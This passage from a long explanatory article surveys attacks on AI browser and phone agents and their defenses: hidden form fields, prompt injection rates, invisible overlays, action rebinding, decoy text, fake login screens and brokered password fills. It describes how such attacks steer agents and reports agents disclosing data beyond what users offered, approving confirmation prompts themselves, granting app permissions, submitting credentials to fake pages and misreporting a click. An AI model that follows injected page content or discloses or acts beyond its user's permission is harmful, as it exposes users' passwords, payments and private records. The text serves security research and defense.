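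The 16% may be the more important result. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls a page's code can copy what visitors type into its ordinary fields, with or without an agent. But older attacks can't obtain a user's request to an assistant, because the user never types it into the website.

The user would have had little chance of noticing, because the agent carried on with the task almost as reliably after the leak as before. The malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages, and warnings in the agent's standing instructions barely changed the results. The study tested single steps with models that are now very old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the underlying weakness doesn't depend on the model. The agent uses one view of the page to decide what to type and another to decide where to type it.

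### Newer results from commercial browser agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included hidden form fields in its tests of a Chrome extension. The company's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports tests in a mode where the agent rarely asked for approval. Across 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety measures and 11.2% with them.

Anthropic also tested a smaller "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types, including hidden form fields and text placed in web addresses and tab titles. New defenses cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not report results for hidden fields separately or give the size of the set, so it's hard to know how reliable the zero is.

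Results for later Claude models vary with the test. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5 when an attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and adds that no browser agent is immune. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported much higher rates for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards.

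No attack on the newer Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's largest improvement over its predecessor in agent safety tests was in resisting prompt injection.

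These are large improvements, but they concern prompt injection in general, and a hidden field can collect extra data even from an agent that resists every injected command. Kuosmanen's form contained only ordinary fields with ordinary labels, and no instructions to an AI model. Anthropic's classifiers scan for hostile commands, including those in hidden text, so they might not flag a concealed box marked "phone number".

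### Visible boxes the agent should leave empty

Agents can also give away too much through fields in plain view, such as an optional box for the shopper's date of birth.

In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this without hidden fields or injected instructions. They built mock websites for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. Each agent received a short summary of what the user was willing to share, which left out one detail the form required. The agent could find that detail in places the user hadn't offered, such as her order history or a folder of medical documents. The forms also had optional boxes with notes suggesting that more information would be useful.

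Across three agent systems and several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.4, the average "unauthorized disclosure" score was about 37%. For completed tasks, it combines how much of the user's own off-limits information the agent submitted, weighted partly by sensitivity, with how much it submitted about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. The figure is therefore not the share of runs in which something leaked.

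The form's wording strongly affected how much some models disclosed. The researchers also ran a version of the product return in which the agent had all the user's records from the start. In that version, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.6% for disclosing the user's own information on a plain form and 91.9% on one with the encouraging notes, while GPT 5.4's score rose from zero to 85.8%. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.4 Mini disclosed nothing on either form, but they also completed fewer returns.

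Cheong and colleagues call the missing detail the main cause of disclosure, and some of their results support this. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing when the summary was complete and scored 58.1% when it wasn't. But in the travel booking, several models disclosed more with a complete summary, apparently because no missing detail drew their attention away from the optional boxes. In the job application, three models made up the missing email address in every run instead of searching for it, which kept the user's records private but spoiled her application.

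Part of the score also reflects normal form-filling. Medical intake forms usually ask for a family contact, so disclosure about other people was close to 100% on the plain medical form too. The study is better evidence that agents tend to answer whatever a form asks than of exactly how often they do. It used desktop Chrome and invented people. A phone may well give an agent more places to look, including messages, photos and signed-in apps.

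### When autofill can search an inbox

How much a form can extract also depends on how much information the software can access. A conventional autofill profile holds perhaps a dozen kinds of information, so even a form with fifty hidden fields gets little beyond contact details, an address and possibly a card. Gemini's autofill in Chrome can draw on a whole Gmail account, so the same form could extract much more.

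The earlier test version could also search Google Photos (Kerns, 2026, *Chrome Canary starts testing a big new autofill upgrade*). A photo library may contain a picture of a passport.

The user started that version by typing a short code into a text field, so she at least chose when it searched. Google said that it received the titles and addresses of the pages where she used the tool and that people might review them, but that nobody could see the information the tool filled in. These assurances cover only Google's handling of the data, and the website still receives whatever goes into the form.

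A hidden field gets nothing if such a feature fills only the box the user has touched, but if it fills the whole form at once, the 2017 trick can collect far more data than it did from a saved profile. An agent with access to the same inbox is riskier still, because nobody touches each box and looks at the suggestion. This is much closer to the situation Cheong and colleagues tested.

### Limiting what goes into the form

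Software should leave invisible fields empty by default, as both autofill studies recommend, but deciding what counts as visible is difficult. Liao and colleagues note that legitimate pages often keep elements transparent until an animation finishes or the user needs them, so software that ignored all transparent elements would break some sites. On a phone, most of a long form is also off the screen at any moment.

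Fu and Wang suggest using a model that can interpret images to decide which fields to fill, and a phone agent usually has one already. The agent could type only into fields it has found in the current screenshot, scrolling to reach the others, while ordinary code confirms that the field about to receive the text is the one in the screenshot. SeeAct had no such safeguard, so its second stage could choose a field that was invisible to its first stage.

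A visibility rule does not stop an agent from filling in a visible box for a date of birth, so the agent also has to enter only the information the task needs. In the travel booking, strict instructions alone cut Cheong and colleagues' score for disclosing the user's own information from 34.9% to 8.8%, but the share of bookings completed fell from 50% to 31.7%. Under these instructions, two of the models put placeholders even in required boxes.

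A separate check just before the agent submitted the form worked better. A second model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from the summary. Disclosure of the user's own information fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and of other people's from 43.9% to 1.4%, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. The test was fairly small, with one agent system, three models and ten runs for each combination of model and task.

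The check skips required boxes, and GPT 5.4 sometimes put sensitive details in them. It therefore depends on websites marking only the necessary boxes as required, which a dishonest site has no reason to do. The check also runs after the agent has typed the values. Lin and colleagues observed that a page can read values before submission, and this applies to agents as much as to autofill. A designer would do better to compare the values with the user's summary before the agent types any of them.

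Cheong and colleagues argue that showing the user what the agent will enter and asking for approval at the end achieves little, because the form already seems complete and the agent has already opened records she didn't offer. If the model runs on a company's servers, the contents of those records have also left the phone, even if she rejects the form. Preventing this requires the agent to get her permission before it opens a new source.

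The user also needs to see the values, or at least a precise description of them. In Fu and Wang's tests, 10 of the 17 products that could fill in personal details didn't specify which details they would enter. All 22 that could fill in a card did specify this, so there is probably no technical obstacle to doing the same for an address.

When an agent shows the user the values it will enter in a form, the page must not be able to extract any information from that display. Chrome and related browsers used to preview values inside the form when the user's pointer passed over an autofill suggestion. Lin and colleagues showed that a page could infer those values from small changes in the form's appearance, even if the user never accepted the suggestion. On a desktop, a page could test 100,000 possible values, such as card numbers, in four or five seconds. A phone agent can avoid this by showing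 the values in its own window before any reach the page.

For a grocery order, that window needs to show little more than a name, an address, a phone number and the identity of the shop. The shopper would probably notice her date of birth in a list that short but might miss it among thirty entries, so the agent should remove what the order doesn't need before asking her to look.

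## Taps and screens that mislead the agent or its user

Even when a form asks for exactly the right details, the shopper or her agent can tap a button and have the tap register on something else. When an attacker arranges this, it is called clickjacking.

In the oldest version, a malicious web page loads a genuine site in an invisible frame and places it over a harmless-looking button. The visitor thinks she is pressing the button, but her click goes to the genuine site, where she may be signed in. Websites can now block browsers from displaying them inside other sites' frames, which makes this version much less useful to attackers. Password managers' menus turned out to have a similar weakness.

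### When a page can hide the password manager's menu

On desktop computers, password managers usually run as browser extensions. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) points out that browsers give these extensions no dedicated interface for managing passwords. Many extensions therefore add their menu of saved entries to the web page.

A page's code can change how anything on the page looks, including the password manager's menu. The CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025), a notice from a US-sponsored body that helps vendors deal with software flaws, explains that a page can make the menu invisible while it still responds to clicks. The visitor sees a cookie notice and clicks to dismiss it, but her click selects an entry in the menu. The password manager then fills in a form as if she had asked it to, and the page can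 read the form's contents.

Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, presented this problem at the DEF CON conference in August 2025. He tested 11 password managers and found all of them vulnerable in their default configuration. According to The Hacker News (2025), one click anywhere on an attacker's site could give away card details, personal data or login credentials, including one-time codes.

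1Password says that a single click can release at most one matching item. Domain matching also still applies to passwords, so stealing one requires a flaw in the site it belongs to. Socket (2025), a software security company, gives the examples of a flaw that lets the attacker run code on the site and the takeover of one of its subdomains. A subdomain takeover can work because 1Password matches logins to the parent domain by default, although users can require the exact address. A passkey would give the attacker only a signature for one login.

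Names and addresses don't have this protection, so a malicious page can obtain them without breaking into anything.

On 19 August, Socket listed the password managers Bitwarden, 1Password, LastPass, LogMeOnce and Apple's iCloud Passwords as still vulnerable. It had removed Enpass from the list after a correction, and the other five managers had presumably already released fixes. Bitwarden announced a fix the next day, but Tóth listed the version with the fix as still vulnerable.

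1Password, which already showed an alert before filling in a card, also submitted an update on 20 August that let users turn on similar alerts for other data. A page can't hide the card alert because the browser draws it. 1Password didn't claim to have removed the problem. LastPass already asked for confirmation before filling in addresses and cards. It announced a rule to detect the most common way of hiding the menu, and acknowledged that other ways would remain.

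By 17 October, the CERT Coordination Center had notified seven vendors, including Enpass, and had no statement from any of them. It recorded their status as unknown, which doesn't mean their products were still vulnerable.

1Password argues that no complete technical fix exists, because methods for detecting a disguised menu either miss some attacks or break legitimate sites. As a vendor, 1Password has an interest in taking this position, but the trouble with Bitwarden's first fix gives the argument some support. The CERT Coordination Center also concludes that no single party can remove the problem. It says websites have to protect their pages, vendors have to harden their extensions, and users have to manage the remaining risk.

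This seems right for passwords, since stealing one also requires a flaw in the genuine site. It is less convincing for addresses, where a vendor could require the same browser-drawn alert that 1Password uses for cards. According to its current guidance, 1Password leaves that alert off by default for personal details, probably because people fill in addresses often and would soon tire of an extra alert.

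An agent is no better than a person at noticing an invisible layer, because the layer doesn't appear in its screenshot. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) tested this by placing an invisible layer over a checkout page on a desktop computer. The layer caught the agent's click in all 45 trials with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent reported that it had pressed "Place Order", but the form went to the attacker. The attacker already had software running on the computer. Xu didn't test a password manager's menu, but an agent that dismisses a cookie notice would presumably trigger a hidden menu just as a person would.

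Android phones are less exposed to this form of clickjacking because the operating system handles the list of suggestions and web pages can't restyle it. iPhones have some exposure, and 1Password told people who use it with Safari on iOS to install the August update too.

### How one Android app can interfere with another

A malicious Android app can open another app and bring it to the front without any special permission. If the user has given it permission, it can also draw over other apps, and with accessibility access it can monitor what they show and what the user types. It can't make another app's buttons invisible, because Android isolates apps from each other.

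These abilities were a problem before phones had agents. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) showed that an app with no permissions could use Android's screen animations to misdirect a person's taps and get around Android's permission prompts. All 20 people in the paper's user study failed to notice at least one version of the attack. Exploit Intel's record for *CVE-2025-48597* describes an overlay flaw in Android versions including 14 and 15 that could trick a user into accepting a permission. The record links to a patch and to Android's December 2025 security bulletin, and lists no known exploitation.

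The main studies of phone agents all assume that the user has already installed a malicious app. This is a substantial requirement, and people who install apps only from well-vetted stores face less risk. The studies differ in how much else the attacker needs.

### When the user and the agent see different things

An agent can read things on a phone that its user can't see, as with hidden form fields. This can happen even if the agent works only from screenshots, which may contain text too faint for a person to notice, or content that the front camera covers on the real display.

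In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an app's publisher could use these differences to steer an agent. They modified 13 open-source Android apps, adding misleading content and a decoy button that users would be unlikely to notice. They fixed the content before the test tasks began, so the attacker didn't need to know what a user would ask for. Pressing the decoy did no harm and only recorded that the agent had been steered to it.

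The researchers ran 546 tasks with five agent frameworks and three models. In the running apps, the agents pressed the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of tasks on average. The rate was 77.4% in a simpler test that changed the agent's view of the screen directly and counted only its first action. Some tasks required things the app couldn't do, which might have made the agents easier to mislead. But the average on the original benchmark tasks was slightly higher, at 71.2% in the running apps.

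The most effective single type of misleading content suggested that the app wasn't ready to use until the agent pressed the decoy. Guo and colleagues' false logins worked similarly.

More reasoning didn't help when Li and colleagues ran one agent, AutoDroid, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at four reasoning levels. On tasks the apps supported, the agent was misled in 43.3% of runs at the lowest level and 79.1% at the highest. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the planted text as evidence. Testing one agent with one fairly small model gives only weak evidence about larger models, but the result does count against treating longer reasoning as a defense.

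The researchers also tested whether 195 people could see the faint text. Of these, 186 examined screenshots and nine used a modified app on their own phones. Nobody noticed the text unprompted. Even after the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% of the screenshot group couldn't see it.

This limits what a user can achieve by watching her agent. She might see it tap a part of the screen that looks empty, but she couldn't tell why. She would probably also miss the text if she reviewed the agent's screenshots later.

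The publisher in this study needed no special permission because the misleading content was in its own app. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed that a different app can add faint text to the screen if the user has allowed it to draw over other apps. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read such text in at least 18 of 20 attempts at every level of faintness tested. That experiment used a harmless phrase and measured only whether the models could read it, so Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that agents act on what they read.

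### When the screen changes before the tap

An agent chooses each tap from a screenshot taken seconds earlier. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports average delays between screenshot and action of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in five open-source Android agents, depending on the agent and the task. Xu measured an average of 6.51 seconds for a desktop agent using Claude Opus 4.6.

Qian and colleagues call their attack action rebinding. In their example, a user asks her agent to write a note in a malicious notes app. The agent captures the screen, and its model correctly selects the new-note button. While the model is working, the notes app opens a shopping app whose purchase button is in the same place, so the agent's tap buys something.

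The agent's decision was right for the screen it had seen, and that screen contained no hostile instructions for a prompt injection filter to detect. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that point on the screen, and the agents could not specify which app should receive it.

The researchers tested six agents on 15 unauthorized actions, including sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and making a purchase. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. Results varied more for actions that needed several taps. Each agent carried out between 10 and 15 of the actions. The purchase succeeded with three agents and failed with one, and the other two didn't support it.

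The malicious app needed none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, although some of the longer attacks also used notifications. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal flagged the app. The attacker did need to know the target app's layout and the agent's usual delay, and the user had to have her agent use the malicious app. The 100% rate therefore measures how reliably the attack works once an attacker has prepared it, not how often users would encounter one.

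Confirmation dialogs gave limited protection because the agent could answer them itself. The agents accepted a request to confirm a deletion in one of 60 trials when it appeared without relevant context, but in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first shown a plausible reason for deleting something. In the latter case, acceptance rates for individual agents ranged from 30% to 100%.

Telling an agent to use only certain apps didn't help either. When an unexpected app appeared, the restricted agent treated this as an error and returned to the malicious app, which could then redirect its next tap. The agent had to enforce this restriction itself. If the operating system blocked taps to any other app, the redirected tap would presumably fail.

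Once the malicious app had opened Android's accessibility settings, the agents often went through the remaining steps and granted it access without further redirection. Android makes this process laborious so that people won't do it by accident, but the extra steps don't deter an agent. Permissions are therefore a weaker barrier when an attacker can mislead a program that is able to grant them.

### When another app imitates the right one

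If the agent's screenshot already shows a false screen, an attacker doesn't have to change the screen before the agent taps. Zhang and colleagues told five agents to log in to WeChat, a messaging and payment app. When their malicious app detected WeChat opening, it covered it with a fake login screen. All five agents entered the credentials there in all 20 trials.

The agents had the password as text and judged the screen by its appearance, much as the browser agents did with Guo and colleagues' fake logins. On a phone, though, they could have learned from the operating system that another app was in front.

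This was one of seven attacks in the study, and every agent tested was vulnerable to at least six of them. The agents were AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA, which run on a computer and control the phone through Android's debugging channel. The researchers tested them on a Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Moto G100 with Android 15.

| What the malicious app did | Access it needed | Agents affected |
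|---|---|---|
| Showed the agent text too faint for people to see | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Put text where the phone's hardware hides it from people | Permission to draw over other apps | 5 of 5 |
| Imitated a login screen | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Altered a screenshot before the agent received it | Access to shared storage | 4 of 5 |
| Intercepted text the agent was sending to an app | None | 3 of 5 |
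| Read text as the agent entered it | Accessibility access | 5 of 5 |
| Ran a command on the computer controlling the agent | Depended on how the attacker reached the agent | 4 of 5 |

Several of these weaknesses come from how developers built the agents. MobA largely avoided the altered screenshots because it sends each image directly to the computer without saving it on the phone. The way Open-AutoGLM encodes text kept it from running the attacker's command. Other developers could make similar changes without waiting for a better model. Reading text as it is entered isn't specific to agents, since an app with accessibility access can do the same when a person types.

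The imitation login is harder to dismiss as a coding mistake because, according to Zhang and colleagues, Android gives these agents no trusted sign that distinguishes a genuine screen from an attacker's copy. The need for accessibility access is an obstacle for the attacker, since the user has to turn it on, but malicious apps have often persuaded people to do so by posing as useful tools.

None of the three main studies tested an assistant that ships with a phone, and Zhang and colleagues say that such assistants and iPhones need separate analysis. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested a commercial phone agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, but used sound to mislead it rather than overlays or misdirected taps.

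Google's phone agent captures the screen through Android's own framework and works on a virtual display, so the attacks on debugging tools and saved screenshots probably wouldn't work against it. It's less clear what would happen if an app on its allowlist contained a decoy like those in Li and colleagues' study. The allowlist makes a malicious publisher less likely, but the agent would still receive a screenshot of everything the app had drawn.

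### Fixes for prompts, overlays and taps

A prompt that releases a password or card should come from the browser or operating system, as 1Password's card alert does, so that the page or app requesting the data can't control it. A phone's prompt also needs protection from other apps, since TapTrap misdirected people's taps onto Android's own permission dialogs.

Drawing the prompt safely doesn't help if the agent can press "Allow" itself, and the action-rebinding results suggest that an attacker could often get it to. For a sensitive step, the prompt should require something only the user can provide, such as a fingerprint. Ordinary code should decide when to show the prompt because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that has seen a manipulated screen may not recognize the action as sensitive, and then it would never ask for confirmation.

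Blocking overlays during logins and payments would stop other apps from adding faint text or covering buttons. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes some steps in this direction. Android is adding warnings about apps that use accessibility access to keep imperceptible content on the screen. On Android 17, an optional mode called Advanced Protection removes accessibility access from every app that isn't labeled as an accessibility tool.

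That mode would have prevented the imitation login in Zhang and colleagues' test if the malicious app didn't carry the label. It would presumably also disable independent agents that rely on the same access, which some users will see as a drawback. But a ban on overlays wouldn't affect action rebinding, because the malicious app opens another app. It also wouldn't affect a decoy that the publisher has built into its own app.

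Checking the screen again just before the tap addresses action rebinding more directly. Xu built a desktop version that takes a new screenshot before each click, compares it with the one the model saw, and cancels the click if they differ too much. It also looks for suspicious new windows. In 180 trials with Claude Opus 4.6, it blocked every attempt at two attacks that put a visible window on the screen. It added less than a tenth of a second to each click and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. A phone version might raise more false alarms, because shopping apps often have moving banners and countdowns.

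The same check stopped only one of 45 trials with the invisible layer over the checkout page, and that was because of an unrelated flicker in the browser. The check compares pictures, so it can't detect a layer that doesn't change how the page looks.

The agent's software should also check which app is in front. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the app before and after each action and keeping a list of the apps expected for the task. For a purchase, the check before the action matters more, because discovering the wrong app afterward doesn't cancel the order. That earlier check would have caught both the imitation of WeChat and the shopping app that replaced the notes app.

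A different app could still come to the front in the short time between the check and the tap. Android could prevent the tap from reaching it by letting an agent name the intended app with each tap and discarding the tap if a different app is in front. For passwords, a password manager that verifies app signatures already provides a similar safeguard.

Checking that an app is genuine doesn't protect against a decoy inside it. Li and colleagues suggest compressing or blurring screenshots so that faint text disappears, having noticed that small models often ignored such text. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest increasing the contrast until the text becomes obvious or washes out. Neither team reports testing its suggestion, and blurring could make it harder for an agent to read small print that the user wants it to read.

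A simpler measure is to mask the parts of each screenshot that the phone's hardware covers. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a workaround, because the underlying problem is the display's design. It still looks worth doing, because the shopper can't see anything in those areas, so her agent has no good reason to read or tap there.

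## Filling in a password without showing it to the agent

The agents that typed a WeChat password into an imitation login screen could do so because they had the password as text. In a brokered fill, a password manager enters the password instead, and the agent only finds the login page and continues the task afterward.

1Password announced its first version of this, Secure Agentic Autofill, in October 2025, to replace a habit that Wang describes in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. Agents would stop at a login and wait for a person to type the password, so people gave them their passwords directly, which left copies in prompts and logs. A takeover avoids leaving these copies, but the user has to come back and log in herself, whereas a brokered fill only requires her to approve the login.

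### From the login page to the filled form

1Password has published a detailed account of how its software works with Claude on a Mac. A phone version would need much the same steps, but Android or iOS would have to make some of the checks that macOS makes.

Suppose the shopper asks Claude to reorder her groceries on the shop's website. She first has to connect the Claude app to 1Password, a one-time step. 1Password uses macOS to confirm that the program asking to connect has a valid signature from Anthropic's developer account, and it rejects any program that isn't on its list of approved partners. Each time Claude starts a new session, 1Password issues a fresh set of cryptographic keys. It accepts later requests only with proof that they come from that session, so another browser extension can't get a password by posing as Claude.

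When Claude reaches the shop's login page, it requests a login from 1Password and can include a short reason. Text on a web page may have prompted the request, so 1Password treats the whole request as unverified. It uses the request only to search for matching entries, and it shows the reason as plain text so that the reason can't look like 1Password's own buttons or warnings.

The 1Password app then shows the shopper which login Claude has requested and preselects the likely entry. She can approve it, choose another or refuse. According to Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, she confirms her choice with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, so the agent can't approve the request itself.

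If she approves, the 1Password app encrypts the entry and sends it to 1Password's browser extension. A relay on the Mac carries the message but can't read it. The extension keeps the entry encrypted in memory and deletes it when the task ends, the browser closes, or nine hours pass, whichever comes first.

The extension fills the form only if the page matches a website saved with the entry. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password enters the username and password, submits the form and checks whether the submission went through. If it didn't, 1Password clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again. Claude learns the entry's title, username and saved websites, and whether the login worked.

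1Password submits the form itself, so Claude doesn't have to press "Sign in" while the password is still on the page. Ordinary autofill leaves the completed form there until someone presses the button. The password box shows only dots, but software that can read the page's contents may be able to read the password behind them.

1Password also has an Agentic Mode, which removes its menus and notices from any tab that an agent controls. Removing the menus should protect the agent from the clickjacking attacks that password managers faced in 2025.

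Some of this protection depends on Anthropic. 1Password verifies the Claude app when the user connects it, then relies on the app to report its sessions accurately. The pause during the fill also appears to depend on Claude's software. A compromised Claude app would still need the user's approval for each login, but it might keep reading the page while 1Password filled in the form. 1Password also accepts that malicious software with enough access to the Mac could interfere with the process.

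The user can also weaken the protection. If the right login doesn't appear, 1Password advises her on its help page to check that the website saved with the entry matches the login page, and to edit the entry if it doesn't. This is sensible when a shop has changed its address, but on a fake login page it would remove the check that stops 1Password from offering her login there.

All of this is the vendors' own description of their design rather than a test result, though it is specific enough for outside researchers to test.

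### When the credential manager is another AI model

A designer might hope to get similar protection by giving the passwords to a second AI agent and telling it to guard them. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, tested an arrangement like this in a desktop browser. Their agents had different jobs, such as shopping and social media, and only the "credential manager" could look up the user's saved logins. The others had to ask it for help.

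In the test, the user had a saved Amazon login and asked for help with an email that contained a product link. The link led to a page at ebuy.shop that imitated Amazon's login page. The user told the agents to open the link, so every run reached the fake page. The results therefore show what the agents did on that page, but not how often they would end up there.

The team submitted the real username and password in every run with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92% of runs with GPT-5.2, and in 69% with GPT-5.4. Across all four models, it did so in 130 of 144 runs.

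The researchers also gave the task to single agents that could look up the saved logins directly. With the Claude models and GPT-5.2, these agents did about as badly as the teams, so a separate credential manager added little or no protection. With GPT-5.4, the single agent gave the login away in only 11% of runs, so the credential manager made leaks considerably more likely.

Malla and Siby think this happens partly because each agent summarizes the task for the next one. The credential manager is told that another agent needs the Amazon login, but not that the request began with a link in an email. It then accepts the request without checking the page.

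Adding security warnings to the agents' instructions reduced disclosure from 100% to 75% for the GPT-5.2 team and from 92% to 58% for the GPT-5.4 team, but hardly changed it for the Claude teams. Having the agents plan their steps first reduced disclosure by the GPT-5.4 team but raised it from zero to 33% for the single GPT-5.4 agent.

In a few runs, the agents noticed that the page's address, ebuy.shop, didn't belong to Amazon. They looked for a login saved for that address and found none. A password manager would have stopped there. But in three of the five runs where the researchers recorded an agent noticing something wrong, the agent then looked up the Amazon login and submitted it.

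This is probably the clearest argument for enforcing the rule in code. The agents had made the right comparison, but nothing obliged them to act on the result. Under 1Password's rules, the second attempt would also have failed, because the software fills an entry only on a page that matches it, even if the user selects a different entry in the prompt.

Malla and Siby, like Iqbal, call for controls outside the model. They didn't test a broker like 1Password's, so their study is more evidence against relying on the model's judgment than evidence that 1Password's design works. The study used a simulated web and a single type of fake page. Still, the agents failed at judging a request, and it is hard to see why the same models would do better on a phone.

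### Which agents and phones have a broker

Secure Agentic Autofill initially worked only with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. The user approves a login on her own device, and 1Password sends the credentials over an encrypted channel to its extension in a remote browser. This could suit phones well, as they would only have to handle the approval. But 1Password's setup instructions for developers call for its desktop app.

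The Claude version came next, launching on 16 July for Macs only, according to 9to5Mac's *1Password now lets Claude sign in to websites without seeing your passwords* (2026). Anthropic describes it as a beta for customers on paid plans.

On 22 October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends brokered fills to more personal assistants. The first new integrations were Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot. On its product page, 1Password promised both "across all platforms" within days but warned that availability could vary by device and region. Anthropic said its Claude Duet assistant would follow soon. McNeal (2026), in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access*, lists Perplexity and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots among the connections still to come.

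Muse and Grok Bot are therefore the most likely of these agents to offer brokered fills on a phone. "All platforms" presumably includes Android and iOS. But 1Password describes its agentic autofill as a way to sign in through a browser, so it may not work for an agent using the grocery shop's native app.

Google has its own version for Chrome. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* states that Google Password Manager "does not share your passwords with Gemini in Chrome". The page doesn't explain how the password is filled in, so this claim is harder to assess than 1Password's. The instructions cover Chrome on a computer and rule out iPhones and iPads, but they don't make clear whether the password manager can sign in for Chrome's agent on Android.

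| Broker | Agents | Where it works | How the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Agentic Autofill | Agents using Browserbase | Remote browsers | For each request, by default |
| 1Password for Claude | Claude's desktop app and browser extension | Macs | For each request |
| 1Password for Agents | Muse and Grok Bot first | "All platforms", from late October 2026 | Frequency varies by integration |
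| Google Password Manager | Gemini in Chrome | Computers; Android unclear; not iPhone or iPad | For each site, removable at any time |

With 1Password for Claude, approval lasts no longer than the agent's session. When a user allows Gemini to sign in to a particular site, however, Chrome adds the site to a list of those Gemini can log in to automatically, and this permission seems to last until she removes it. She may welcome that for a shop she uses every week, but if an injected instruction sends Gemini to the same shop, Gemini might log in without asking her.

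A broker also can't fill in everything in the grocery order. 1Password for Claude fills in usernames, passwords and the one-time codes that 1Password generates for a saved login. The shopper's code arrives by text message, so she would have to enter it herself or let the agent read her messages, which would partly defeat the purpose of the broker.

The Claude version does not yet support cards or addresses, though 9to5Mac reports that 1Password plans to add them. It doesn't work with passkeys either, so a shopper who has switched to a passkey might have to keep a password on the account just so her agent can log in.

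### Apple's automatic password changes

Changing a password is more difficult than logging in, and Apple has attempted to automate it. On 8 June 2026, it announced that its Passwords app would replace weak and compromised passwords automatically, according to MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026). The app already warned people about such passwords, but they had to visit each site and change the password themselves. With the new feature, planned for iOS 27 and macOS 27, they would only have to start the process.

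Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence can now replace weak passwords without user intervention* quotes Apple's description of how Apple Intelligence, the company's AI system, replaces the passwords. It uses the Safari browser to sign in to each website and set a strong password, which the Passwords app then saves. Apple says the AI runs partly on the user's device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, which handles more complex requests on servers without storing the user's data there.

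This describes where Apple processes the data, not whether the AI model sees the passwords. Apple makes the browser, the password manager and the AI system, so it could build a strict broker without coordinating with another company. Tsai (2026), in *Agentic Password Updates*, considers it possible that Apple designed the feature this way, but still finds it creepy that software would move through websites while logged in as him.

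Unlike a normal login, a password change could lock the user out if the website accepts the new password but the Passwords app fails to save it. Tsai quotes a user who had seen Safari fail to save passwords it generated. A careful design would keep both the old and new passwords until the user had logged in with the new one.

Websites could make password changes easier for the AI by using an existing web standard for publishing the location of their password-change page at a predictable address. Tsai points out that the AI would still have to work out the rest of the process on each site.

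The early results were poor. Tsai quotes the reviewer Dan Moren, who tried the feature in the public beta of iOS 27. It selected 18 passwords as ones it could change, but updated only 5 of them. Jason Snell, reviewing macOS 27, reported a success rate of about 8%. These are two people's experiences, and they show how often the feature changed a password, not whether it exposed one.

Apple left the feature out of the first release of macOS 27. According to Snell's September review, Apple will bring it back later in 2026. The review is about the Mac, so it doesn't show whether the feature is available on iPhones.

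### What can read the password after the fill

A broker has to put the real password into the page for the website to receive it, and while it is there, any script on the page can read it. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and reduces it by filling only matching pages and submitting the form immediately. But a malicious script on the genuine shop's login page would need very little time to read the password. The stand-in password that Oesch and colleagues proposed would be safer.

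Embedded browsers create a further risk on phones. In 2023, researchers in Hyderabad described a flaw they called AutoSpill. When an Android app displayed another company's login page in an embedded browser, several password managers could put the password into the app's own fields, either as well as or instead of the page's fields. The app could then read the password.

1Password said it was preparing an update to stop it from filling an app's own fields with credentials meant for an embedded page. Google responded that Android gave password managers enough information to tell the app's fields from the page's. AutoSpill is now mainly of historical interest, but a broker for phone agents will have to make the same distinction, probably without a person looking at the screen.

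A successful login also creates a new secret, the session token that the website gives the browser to identify it as logged in. A broker that protects the password doesn't protect this token, and someone who copies it may be able to use the account without the password.

In Malla and Siby's test of this, the user asked an agent to buy something and to look online for a fix if it had trouble. The shop's checkout returned an error, and in a forum post the attacker recommended uploading a file of session data to another website. Across teams and single agents combined, the full session data leaked in 32% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 61% to 64% of runs with the other three models.

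The test shop supplied the session data as a file, which probably made the leak easier than it would be on many real sites. The user had also encouraged the agent to follow advice it found online. Even so, the result suggests that the software around the model should hide session tokens from it as carefully as a broker hides passwords, since the model doesn't need to see either.

### What screenshots capture

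A password box normally shows dots, so a screenshot of it reveals little unless someone has chosen to show the password. Usernames and one-time codes are usually readable. In 1Password's design, the agent stops reading the screen during the fill but starts again after the login, when the account's private information is visible.

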